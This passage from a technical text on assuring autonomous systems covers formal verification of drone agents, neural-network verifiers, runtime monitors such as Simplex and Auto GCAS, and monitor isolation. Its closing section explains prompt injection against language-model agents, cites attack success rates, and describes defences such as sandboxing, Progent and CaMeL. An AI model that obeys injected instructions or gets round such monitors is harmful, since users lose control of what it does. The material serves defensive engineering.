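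The first reason is convincing. The comparison with people is weaker, because pilots also have to pass an eyesight test. A drone with mud on its camera never believes that anyone is below, so it satisfies the constraint on every flight, including the one on which it drops a parcel on somebody. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that the accuracy of the beliefs needs its own analysis. In many modern systems those beliefs come from a neural network, which makes that analysis the harder half of the problem. (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, later proposed a three-layer framework for certifying such systems.)

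### Checking an uncrewed aircraft against the Rules of the Air

The most detailed application of the method concerns uncrewed aircraft. A regulator assumes that a qualified pilot will obey the Rules of the Air, so a maker who removes the pilot has to show that the software obeys them instead. The British rules run to about 15,000 words, many of them ambiguous. In a first study, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, picked three:

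- An aircraft that meets another head-on, with a danger of collision, must turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The first two can conflict, and the programmers decided that avoiding a collision takes priority over navigation.

The researchers wrote the agent twice. The first version was a simple set of "if … then" reactions for SPIN, a widely used model checker, which verified each rule in milliseconds. The second was a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, which AJPF took minutes or hours to check. Both versions satisfied all three rules. The researchers then removed the priority from the Gwendolen agent, as a careless programmer might, and AJPF found the resulting error, in which the agent turned right to avoid the other aircraft and then left again to navigate.

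The researchers also gave the agent a more flexible rule. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a sensible pilot would turn left as well. The improved agent did this, which broke the written rule. The researchers then replaced the written rule with three, for oncoming aircraft that intend to turn right, intend to turn left, or give no sign of either, and the agent satisfied all three. They argue, reasonably, that good pilots do the same, but a regulator would have to approve the new rules before the proof was of any use.

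The main study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, raised the number of properties to 23. Some come from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about "airmanship", meaning what competent pilots do without a written rule. The agent takes a simulated aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. It polls seven subsystems in turn, including air traffic control, the fuel gauge and the collision sensor. This prevents them from flooding it with messages and keeps the number of states down.

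| Rule or practice | What AJPF checked in the agent's program | What must hold outside the program |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right when meeting another aircraft head-on | If it believes there is an intruder, it eventually enters the "emergency avoid" phase | The sensor detects the intruder, and the route planner steers right |
| Don't taxi without permission | It never believes it is taxiing unless it believes it has clearance | The flight controls carry out only what the agent orders |
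| Check fuel before taxiing | When it orders a taxi route, it has a belief about the fuel level | The gauge reports the current level, not an old one |
| Re-plan when airspace closes | If it receives a closure notice, it eventually orders a diversion | The notice is true, and the new route is valid |

The first row shows that a proof can leave out much of a rule. The formula doesn't mention turning right, because the route planner handles that. It also requires the change of phase only "eventually", so an agent that changed phase only after a collision could satisfy it. Three rules about avoiding other aircraft share this formula, so the 23 properties amount to fewer than 23 different checks. Webster and colleagues state their assumptions about the sensors and planner. They suggest using tools that can handle time limits to check another rule, which requires aircraft to clear the landing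 area "as soon as it is possible".

For these checks, the researchers assumed that the sensors are always accurate. A companion report, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, adds probabilities to the earlier aircraft model.

### An error that simulated flights missed

The study's best evidence for model checking is that it found a fault nobody had planted. The agent should delete its belief about the fuel level after using it, because otherwise it may hold two such beliefs, only one of them correct. AJPF reported a violation after exploring only 28 states in 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The violating state came at the end of the flight, so the researchers first examined the landing plans, but found nothing wrong. The agent received fuel reports at three points in the mission and failed to delete the one at the start,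 when it planned its taxi route.

With one deletion added, AJPF confirmed the property in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds. It explored 365 states and returned to one it had already seen 261 times. These are tiny numbers for a model checker. Most of the time went into running Java inside a Java-based tool, which executed about 1.7 billion instructions to explore those states.

The team had already run the agent in a detailed flight simulator without noticing the fault, because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. If the aircraft had been too low on fuel for the approach, the agent might have relied on the old, higher figure and approved a route that the aircraft couldn't complete.

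### When the model includes distances

One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, vessel, vehicle or structure. The agent's yes/no inputs contain no distances, so Webster and colleagues built a second model with positions, speeds and headings. In this model, an intruder aircraft flies straight towards the drone at the same height and doesn't react to it. They first checked a single run, then varied the range of the collision sensor from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps. The drone obeyed the 500-foot rule in all 1,001 cases.

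With the longest sensor range, the closest distance between the aircraft was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the flight simulator. The model's drone changed direction instantly, whereas the simulated aircraft needed time to turn. Adding the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second reduced the model's figure to 929 feet. The researchers suspected that the remaining 109-foot difference came partly from the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn.

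Both distances are well above 500 feet, so the conclusion still holds. However, the original model overestimated the distance, which is the dangerous kind of error. If the simulator had given 400 feet, the model would have given about 700, and an aircraft that broke the rule would have been verified as following it.

A more realistic model can also cover fewer of the agent's decisions. With the simple model, the tool tries the intruder alarm both on and off at every step. In the realistic one, the alarm turns on only if a modelled aircraft comes close enough, and the tool never explores what the agent would do in situations that don't arise in the model. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

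### Adding assumptions about the world

Proofs about an agent's beliefs can support conclusions about the world if engineers add explicit assumptions. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that searches a grid for an earthquake survivor. They used AJPF to prove that the robot either believes it sees a person or eventually believes it has visited every square. They assumed that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. From these, they used a separate logic tool to prove that the robot finds the survivor on a three-by-three grid. The last assumption is easy to overlook, but if the person can crawl between squares, the robot may always arrive too late.

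The same approach works for teams. A second robot lifts rubble, and engineers want to know whether the pair will free the survivor. Checking both programs together multiplies the number of states, so the engineers prove separately that the first robot sends a message whenever it finds someone, and that the second frees the person whenever it receives one. Assuming messages arrive, it follows that the team frees anyone the first robot finds. This method, called compositional proof, lets engineers change one robot without repeating the work on the other.

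Fisher, Dennis and Webster also describe a satellite that has to stay on a planned path. No one can prove that it never leaves the path, because a leaking fuel line may push it off. They could prove that the agent forms an intention to return once it notices it is off the path. Their attempt to prove that it would get back failed but exposed several bugs, which probably made it more useful than a successful proof would have been. In one bug, a new order that arrived during the recovery made the satellite try to move to two places at once.

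Another approach models the agent's decisions and physical movement together as a "hybrid automaton". In each state of the automaton, equations describe how quantities such as speed change, and conditions determine when it moves to another state. Proofs about these models can cover physical trajectories. Webster and colleagues cite work by Platzer and Clarke, who proved that a particular roundabout manoeuvre always keeps two aircraft apart. But Dennis and colleagues point out that the common tools handle complicated decision logic poorly, so analysts often replace the decision-maker with a model that can choose any of its possible outputs. The proof must then cover choices that the real agent would never make, and may fail because of them.

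Some engineers translate an existing agent into a model checker's input language instead of running the agent inside the checker. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), including researchers from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, did this in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. They wrote a cockpit assistant in Soar, a long-established rule-based language for agents, and automatically translated its rules for the model checker nuXmv. Conventional model checkers are usually much faster than AJPF, as the comparison with SPIN showed. But the proof then applies to the translation, so an error in the translator could hide an error in the agent.

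### Winikoff's objection

Before most of this work appeared, Winikoff (2010) questioned the direction of the research in *Assurance of Agent Systems*. He accepts that formal methods have a role, but argues that researchers had reduced assurance to whether a program meets its specification, while users want to know whether the system will behave properly once it is running. He also found that the verified programs were toy examples, such as a six-line negotiation program with three agents.

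One proof done by hand concerns a robot that clears rubbish from a grid. The proof defines a number that measures the work left. An explored square counts for the rubbish the robot knows is there, an unexplored square counts for one more than the largest amount any square holds, and rubbish in the robot's grip counts half. Picking up four units lowers the number by two, because the square loses four and the grip adds two. Dropping rubbish in a bin and inspecting a new square also lower it. Moving leaves it unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row. The number must therefore reach zero, at which point the robot has finished. Unlike a model check of one grid, this proof holds for a grid of any size.

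The proof is correct, but it concerns the robot's own records. If a passer-by drops a can on a square that the robot has already cleaned, the record for that square remains zero, and the robot stops and treats the job as done with the can still on the ground. The robot also starts with a complete map of the bins, an assumption Winikoff calls unrealistic. He concludes that verification is only part of the solution and proposes combining it with testing.

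### How many tests a BDI agent needs

Testing BDI agents is also difficult because, when a plan fails, the agent looks for another that serves the same goal. This makes the agent robust but greatly increases the number of possible runs, a problem that Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield measured in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014).

Suppose a goal has two plans, A and B, each consisting of a single action that may work or fail. If the agent gives up after one failure, it can succeed in two ways, through A or through B. If it tries the other plan after a failure, it can also succeed with B after A fails or with A after B fails, which makes four ways. A larger plan that needs two such goals then has 4 × 4 = 16 ways to succeed instead of 2 × 2 = 4, not counting any alternatives to the larger plan itself.

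Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the totals for whole trees of goals and plans. One of their small examples has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions.

| | Ways to succeed | Ways to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives up when a plan fails | 128 | 614 |
| The agent tries another plan | 6.33 trillion | 18.2 trillion |

Running every path in the second row would take nearly 800 years at a thousand tests per second. The aircraft agent in the first Rules of the Air study had 44 plans, though it was structured differently. A model checker avoids much of this work because many paths lead to the same state, which it needs to explore only once.

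Testing every path is an extreme standard, however, and ordinary software isn't expected to meet it either. Winikoff returned to the question in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017) and considered a weaker criterion, under which tests must cover every branch but not every combination of branches. For the tree above, that takes at most a few hundred tests rather than trillions, which weakens the practical case against testing BDI agents.

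But branch coverage would miss the fault in the parcel drone. Two tests, one with an empty garden and one with a person standing in it from the start, would cover both outcomes of the guard and every step of the plan, but neither includes a child who arrives while the winch is moving. Similarly, tests that achieved full MC/DC did not reveal the misplaced bracket in the spoiler software.

Later work answers part of Winikoff's objection. Compositional proof makes large systems easier to verify because engineers can check agents one at a time. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) addresses the gap between the model and the world by using the same written assumptions about the environment for both model checking and runtime monitoring. The model checker explores only events that the assumptions allow, and during operation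 the monitor reports any event that they don't. If messages get lost or a sensor gives impossible readings, the operator at least learns that the proof no longer applies. Neither technique helps if the specification itself is wrong, and a monitor that relied on the drone's muddy camera would report no violation.

### What a neural-network verifier decides

A neural-network verifier can be used on the image-recognition part of the drone, where there are no plans to explore. It checks only whether any input in a given range produces an output that breaks a given rule. It may prove that none does, return an input that does, or run out of time.

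For example, suppose a network with two neurons sets the speed of a delivery robot from the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, between 0 and 10 metres. Each neuron subtracts a fixed number from *d* and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. This common type of neuron is called a ReLU. The first neuron subtracts 2 and the second subtracts 6. The speed, in kilometres per hour, is the first output minus the second.

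The speed must never exceed 5. A quick method calculates the range of each neuron separately. The first can output 0 to 8 and the second 0 to 4, so the speed appears to lie between −4 and 8. This doesn't settle whether the speed can exceed 5, because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same distance. An exact method covers the cases in which each neuron is on or off.

| Distance | First neuron | Second neuron | Speed |
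|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 6 m | *d* − 2 | 0 | *d* − 2, at most 4 |
| 6 to 10 m | *d* − 2 | *d* − 6 | 4 |

Within each row, the speed follows a linear formula, so the verifier can find its maximum exactly. The maximum is 4, and the rule holds for all of the infinitely many distances in the range, which testing alone could not establish. If the limit were 3, the verifier would return a counterexample, such as a distance of 5.5 metres with a speed of 3.5.

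Verification is difficult because there are so many cases. If each of 300 neurons can be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many can't occur, and good verifiers use quick range calculations to discard most of the others, considering a neuron's on and off cases separately only when they have to.

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues made this practical for a realistic controller, using a verifier of the same name. The controller was an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises whether and how sharply to turn. The original was a lookup table of about two gigabytes, too large for many avionics computers, so researchers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance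 to the other aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

The team checked ten properties, most of them on only one or a few of the networks. One property limits the network's score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of more than 100 hours and timed out on the other four. Another property requires the network to either repeat its previous advice or report no conflict if that advice was a gentle left turn and the aircraft are far apart in height. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The paper also proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

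Verifiers have improved greatly since then. The annual competition for these tools now uses the ACAS Xu networks as a standard benchmark of 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes for each, and the leading tool has solved all of them. The sixth competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*). A benchmark added in 2022 uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

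The size of the network means little unless we also know what was proved about it. For ACAS Xu, the verifier checks every position and speed in a large region of the sky, while for VGG-16 it checks only small changes to the pixels of one photograph. A proof might show that the network still recognises a given dog if a few pixels become slightly brighter, but that proof doesn't apply to other photographs.

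Researchers settle for this weaker property because nobody can specify a better one. The inputs of ACAS Xu have a meaning, so engineers can describe "a distant, slower aircraft" with a few inequalities, but no set of inequalities describes all pictures that contain a person. Verifiers are therefore most useful for small controllers with meaningful inputs, and much less useful for perception, which the BDI proofs depend on.

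Even ACAS Xu's properties each concern a single advisory. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond, so engineers still have to prove properties of the network and aircraft together.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Many use ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard constructed inputs that fooled networks a verifier had declared safe for those inputs. The competition's organisers deduct far more points for a wrong answer than they award for a correct one.

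### How aviation gives credit for a proof

Aviation has accepted some proofs in place of tests since 2011, when RTCA published DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. Airbus had already replaced unit tests with proofs for some of its aircraft software, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013).

DO-333 doesn't lower the objectives. An applicant who wants credit for a proof has to justify several things that a research paper can leave open:

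- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, which means that it never declares a false property true.
- The applicant must state and justify every assumption.
- If the proof concerns a model, the applicant must show that the model represents the software for the property in question. If it concerns source code, the applicant must show that the property survives translation into the object code that actually runs.

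Some tests on the real flight computer are still necessary, because a proof about code can't reveal a hardware problem. Structural coverage is meaningless without tests to measure, so the applicant has to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing unintended.

The aircraft agent would meet some of these conditions better than others. AJPF checks the program itself, so the agent's logic needs no separate model. Webster and colleagues note that the checked program can already run on a Java virtual machine. But a manufacturer that rewrites the program in a language more common in avionics has to show that the new version behaves the same way. Webster and colleagues also say that AJPF would need to pass a rigorous qualification process before a regulator could accept its results. Each assumption in the right-hand column of the table above, such as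 accurate sensors or a reliable planner, would also need its own evidence.

For a neural network, the trained weights are both the model and most of the code, so little can go wrong in turning one into the other. Arithmetic is a bigger concern. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry about small differences between the training computers and those on the aircraft, and such differences could also undermine a proof, since one that holds for one kind of rounding may fail for another. A careful engineer could probably deal with this for a network the size of ACAS Xu. For the drone's camera, the applicant could not get that far, because DO-333 gives credit for proving a requirement, and the camera has none precise enough to prove.

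## Runtime monitors, isolation and verified fallback controllers

Engineers who can't prove that a controller is safe can still run it and give a simpler component the power to stop it, a general approach they call run-time assurance. This component, the runtime monitor, watches the running system and intervenes when the system is about to break a stated rule. The controller can then be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because safety depends on the monitor and on whatever takes over from the controller.

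### How Simplex works

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has an advanced controller, which does the normal work and can be as complex as its makers like, and two much simpler parts: a monitor and a fallback controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes these two as "pre-certified". The same steps repeat many times a second:

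1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system would reach by the next check if the command went ahead.
3. The monitor works out whether the fallback could still bring the system to safety from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over at once.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still succeed. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a state is in this set if the system will stay within the allowed states once the fallback takes control. This condition is stricter than not having had an accident yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time.

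The system starts in a recoverable state. At each check, either the next state is also recoverable or the fallback takes over while recovery is still possible, so the system never leaves the recoverable set. This safety argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so developers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement for a verified fallback. The fallback, which can be a neural network, proposes a complete escape plan, and the monitor checks that plan before allowing the next command. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled a group of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

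### A robot in a warehouse

A warehouse robot might have a top speed of 2 m/s and a fallback that brakes in a straight line. It takes 0.1 seconds to react, including the wait for the monitor's next check, and then slows by 1 m/s every second. At full speed, it travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres during the reaction time and another 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres while braking. It needs 2.2 metres to stop, so the monitor must trigger the fallback before the distance to the nearest obstacle falls below that.

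This figure assumes a perfect sensor, a dry floor and a stationary obstacle. The table shows what happens without these assumptions. In the last two rows, a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s until the robot has stopped.

| Situation | Robot travels | Sensor error | Person travels | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle, perfect sensor | 2.2 m | none | none | 2.2 m |
| Sensor may read 0.15 m too far | 2.2 m | 0.15 m | none | 2.35 m |
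| Person walking towards the robot | 2.2 m | 0.15 m | 3.15 m | 5.5 m |
| The same on a slippery floor, braking at 0.8 m/s² | 2.7 m | 0.15 m | 3.9 m | 6.75 m |

The person's movement matters far more than the sensor error, because someone can walk more than three metres in the 2.1 seconds the robot takes to stop. Weaker braking on the slippery floor also gives the person more time to approach.

The monitor also has to allow for people it can't see. If someone could step out from behind a shelf two metres ahead, the robot can safely drive at only about 0.8 m/s, even on a dry floor. A monitor that ignored blind corners could let the robot hit somebody even if it calculated every stopping distance correctly. A developer would have to justify each of these figures in the robot's safety case.

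The robot's recoverable set fits in one formula because only speed and distance matter. Hobbs and colleagues explain that for more complicated machines, engineers often can't find such a formula, or find one that rules out many safe states. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state, and the simulation can end once the manoeuvre reaches a state known to be safe. A ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can fly in circles at a safe height, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Simulation also adapts easily to changed surroundings, but small errors in the model grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

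Engineers must also decide when the advanced controller regains control. If the robot's monitor releases the brakes as soon as the distance is sufficient, the robot may lurch between braking and driving. The monitor can instead hold the brakes until the robot has stopped. Alternatively, it can adjust each command only as much as safety requires, which gives a smoother ride but takes more computation.

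### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The pilot takes the place of the unverified controller. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path comes too close to the ground on a stored terrain map, the system performs the manoeuvre.

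In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make them do so. The designers therefore had to find out how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic pull-up wouldn't bother pilots if it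 began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

The first two priorities also mean that the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

Published counts of rescues differ. An article from the Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting the system to two more types of jet.

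These rescues are good evidence that a simple fallback can work in service. But we can't calculate a failure rate from them, because we don't know how often the system failed to act or pulled up needlessly. The laboratory claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths in which a controllable aircraft hits the ground. Even if that is right, the same rate of prevention could leave many more crashes with a poorly trained neural network, which might fly at the ground by mistake every day, than with a trained pilot, who very rarely does.

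The fallback also needs physical control of the machine. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so installing Auto-GCAS requires new wiring, structural work and a special flight control computer.

### A standard for bounding unproven functions

The American standards body ASTM publishes an aviation standard for this architecture, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The 2017 edition covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft, but the current one may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It divides the safety mechanism into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Its worked examples include a ground-collision avoidance system and an autopilot based on machine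 learning.

The "complex function" inside this mechanism may be software without the usual DO-178C records, including parts bought from the car industry without their source code. The monitor, switch and recovery function must still meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment assigns, which would be Level A if a failure could be catastrophic, as with the airliner's spoilers.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states that the aim is for the architecture to keep any unexpected behavior of the learned component from affecting safety. Developers derive requirements from ASTM F3269, add them to the larger system's specification, and verify them by accepted methods. The standard doesn't itself provide evidence that the architecture achieves this aim. ASTM says only that it expects the practice to help complex functions gain acceptance.

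### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. A shield is a monitor that blocks unsafe actions, often while the program is still learning. Simplex usually deals with continuous quantities, such as speed, whereas a typical shield deals with discrete actions and states.

For example, the warehouse robot might be learning which routes to take. Driving to the next square or waiting uses one unit of battery, and the battery must never run out while the robot is away from its charger. To build the shield, a program marks every state in which the robot is away from the charger with an empty battery. It then repeatedly marks any state from which all possible actions lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. This includes the state in which the robot is two squares from the charger with one unit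 left, because any action would leave it away from the charger with an empty battery.

The unmarked states are the recoverable set, which here means the states in which the battery has at least as many units as there are squares to the charger. When the robot is three squares away with four units left, the shield removes the action of driving one square further out, because that would leave the robot four squares away with three units. The robot can still choose to wait or drive back.

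People and forklifts complicate the calculation, because the program must allow for every move they could make. Each one also multiplies the number of states. A grid of 50 by 50 squares with one robot and two people has about 15.6 billion possible arrangements, before counting the battery. Engineers therefore simplify the model, and the shield's guarantee holds only if the simplified model includes everything that can happen. A robot that trained behind a shield may also never have learned to avoid danger itself, so its operator can't safely remove the shield.

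### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

All these designs assume that the monitor and fallback work as intended. On a shared computer, a faulty or hacked navigation program might overwrite the monitor's memory, take up all the processor's time or send commands straight to the motors. *Certified Control* (2021) states more generally that a monitor provides a trusted base only if developers isolate it appropriately and its check is sufficient for safety.

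One way to isolate a runtime monitor from the agent it checks is to run them on separate computers. Another is to rely on the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and devices. An ordinary kernel such as Linux has millions of lines of code, and a fault in any of them might let one program interfere with another. seL4 is a much smaller kernel, with roughly 10,000 lines. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves as specified. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, a program can't change memory that it has no permission to change. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

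These proofs assume that the hardware works and the start-up code sets the system up correctly. Devices that write directly to memory need separate restrictions, because they can bypass the kernel's checks. Memory protection doesn't guarantee that the robot's monitor runs in time to apply the brakes, so engineers have to analyse the timing separately. And if the configuration gives the navigation program direct access to the motors, seL4 will deliver whatever commands the program sends.

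The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The teams rebuilt critical software in languages that rule out common memory errors, checked models of how the components fit together, and used seL4 to separate critical programs from the rest.

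DARPA then hired professional hackers to attack the vehicles. They had more access than an outsider would normally get, including control of a non-critical component that ran Linux and handled a camera. They failed to break out of that component or disrupt the flight controls.

The HACMS proofs covered the kernel and selected properties of the other software. They didn't cover the sensors, the radio link or most of the vehicles' behaviour. The attacks tested the whole system, including the parts without a proof, but a failed attack shows only that those attackers didn't find a way in. HACMS is therefore strong evidence that engineers can isolate a critical component from a compromised one, but it doesn't show that the critical component makes safe decisions.

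### What a monitor misses

Even a perfectly isolated monitor depends on its sensors. A laser scanner's beam may pass through a glass door, and the monitor would then let the robot drive into the glass at full speed. Monitors can check that readings keep arriving and lie within a reasonable range, but the distance to the wall behind the door would pass both checks. Copying the sensor or the software doesn't help when both copies make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) identifies such shared faults as common in learned components and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead.

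A monitor also needs a safe state to switch the system into. Auto GCAS can switch itself off after a fault because a pilot is on board. The warehouse robot can stop, though it may then block a fire exit. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and a drone with a failing motor may have no safe option. A language-model agent can't undo a command that deleted the only copy of some data, so any check on its tool calls has to happen before they run.

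Finally, the monitor checks only for hazards that someone has specified. A robot whose monitor measures distances at knee height may drive under a raised forklift load, and a robot that never hits anyone may still carry a leaking drum of solvent through the canteen.

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) see run-time assurance as a response to the limits of design-time analysis. Conventional risk analysis assumes that engineers can examine every cause of danger and build in a remedy for each. Sifakis and Harel consider this unrealistic for autonomous systems, whose surroundings are too complex. They describe a trend towards mechanisms that act during operation, but maintain that simulation and testing remain the only feasible ways to assess the whole system.

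Engineers don't have to list every cause of danger to use a run-time monitor. The robot's monitor brakes whether the navigation program chose a bad route because of a coding error, a strange shadow or a hacker. But engineers still have to list the harmful outcomes, which was already the hard part for the database agent. Run-time assurance works best when many different causes lead to a few outcomes that the monitor can measure, such as a collision.

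### The protective channel in industry

Industrial engineers have long paired complex controllers with simple safety devices. A chemical plant may have a complex computer to control the process and a separate, simple device to shut it down if the pressure gets too high. Under IEC 61508, the shutdown device must meet a safety integrity level, while the control computer can be ordinary equipment as long as its makers don't claim too low a failure rate for it. The car standard ISO 26262 has a similar rule, which in the extreme case lets a car maker apply the full rigour of ASIL D to a simple channel and only normal quality management to the complex one.

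Both standards require evidence that the two channels are independent. If the control computer lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years and the shutdown device fails one time in 500, an explosion should occur about once in 5,000 years. This estimate is wrong if both rely on the same pressure gauge, because a stuck gauge makes both fail. Many warehouse robots therefore carry a certified safety scanner that can cut power to the motors without involving the navigation software.

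The remaining risk also depends on how often the complex channel fails. Suppose a robot's navigation software would hit someone once every 100 hours, and an independent monitor prevents 98% of these collisions. The robot would still hit someone every 5,000 hours on average, which is twenty times the highest rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 allows. A fleet of 100 such robots, each working 20 hours a day, would average one collision every two and a half days. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

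## Restricting what language-model agents can do

A language-model agent affects the world only through its tools, so a program between the model and the tools can check every call before it runs. This matters most when the agent reads text from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. Attackers often hide these instructions in text the agent will read during a task, such as an e-mail, a web page or a database comment field.

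Developers can tell the model to ignore such instructions, but this gives no guarantee. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's e-mail as one long text, and only its training makes it give the rules priority. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that defences that filter the incoming text, mark it as untrusted or repeat the user's task after it also rely on learned behaviour. In their tests without any added defence, 36.1% of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. They warn against concluding too much from the second result, because attackers who adapted their methods to the model had some success against every leading model in a large test.

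### Taking tools away

The simplest restriction is to give the agent only the tools it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. For example, an agent that answers questions about deliveries needs to read orders but not delete them. Engineers can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has issued interim advice on restricting AI agents, after several well-publicised incidents in which agents did things nobody had sanctioned. According to the trade publication Professional Security, the centre advises organisations always to run agents in a "robust sandbox" and to be able to halt them immediately. If a failure would do more harm than an organisation can tolerate, the centre advises adding safeguards beyond those built into the model. It plans to publish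 formal guidance later.

Fixed permissions tend to be too broad, because they have to cover every task the agent might receive. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a system called Progent that narrows them for each task by generating a policy from the user's request and enforcing it on the tool calls that follow. If an employee asks for a summary of today's complaints, the policy can let the agent read mail but not send it. A stranger's e-mail can't influence a policy that Progent wrote before the agent opened the message, but the language model that writes the policy can still make a mistake.

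*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the strictest design, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. The paper recommends building narrower agents because general-purpose ones are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. But even a narrow agent often has to read a stranger's message and act on its contents.

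### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses two language models to handle tasks that involve untrusted text. The planner receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose an employee of the online shop types: "Find the courier's latest e-mail about order 4417 and send the customer the tracking number." The planner turns this into a short program:

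```
mail    = latest_email(sender="courier", about="order 4417")
number  = extract("tracking number", mail)
address = customer_address(order=4417)
send_email(to=address, text=number)
```

The `extract` step sends the e-mail to the quarantined model, which returns a tracking number. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the four lines and stores the results. The planner never receives the e-mail's contents.

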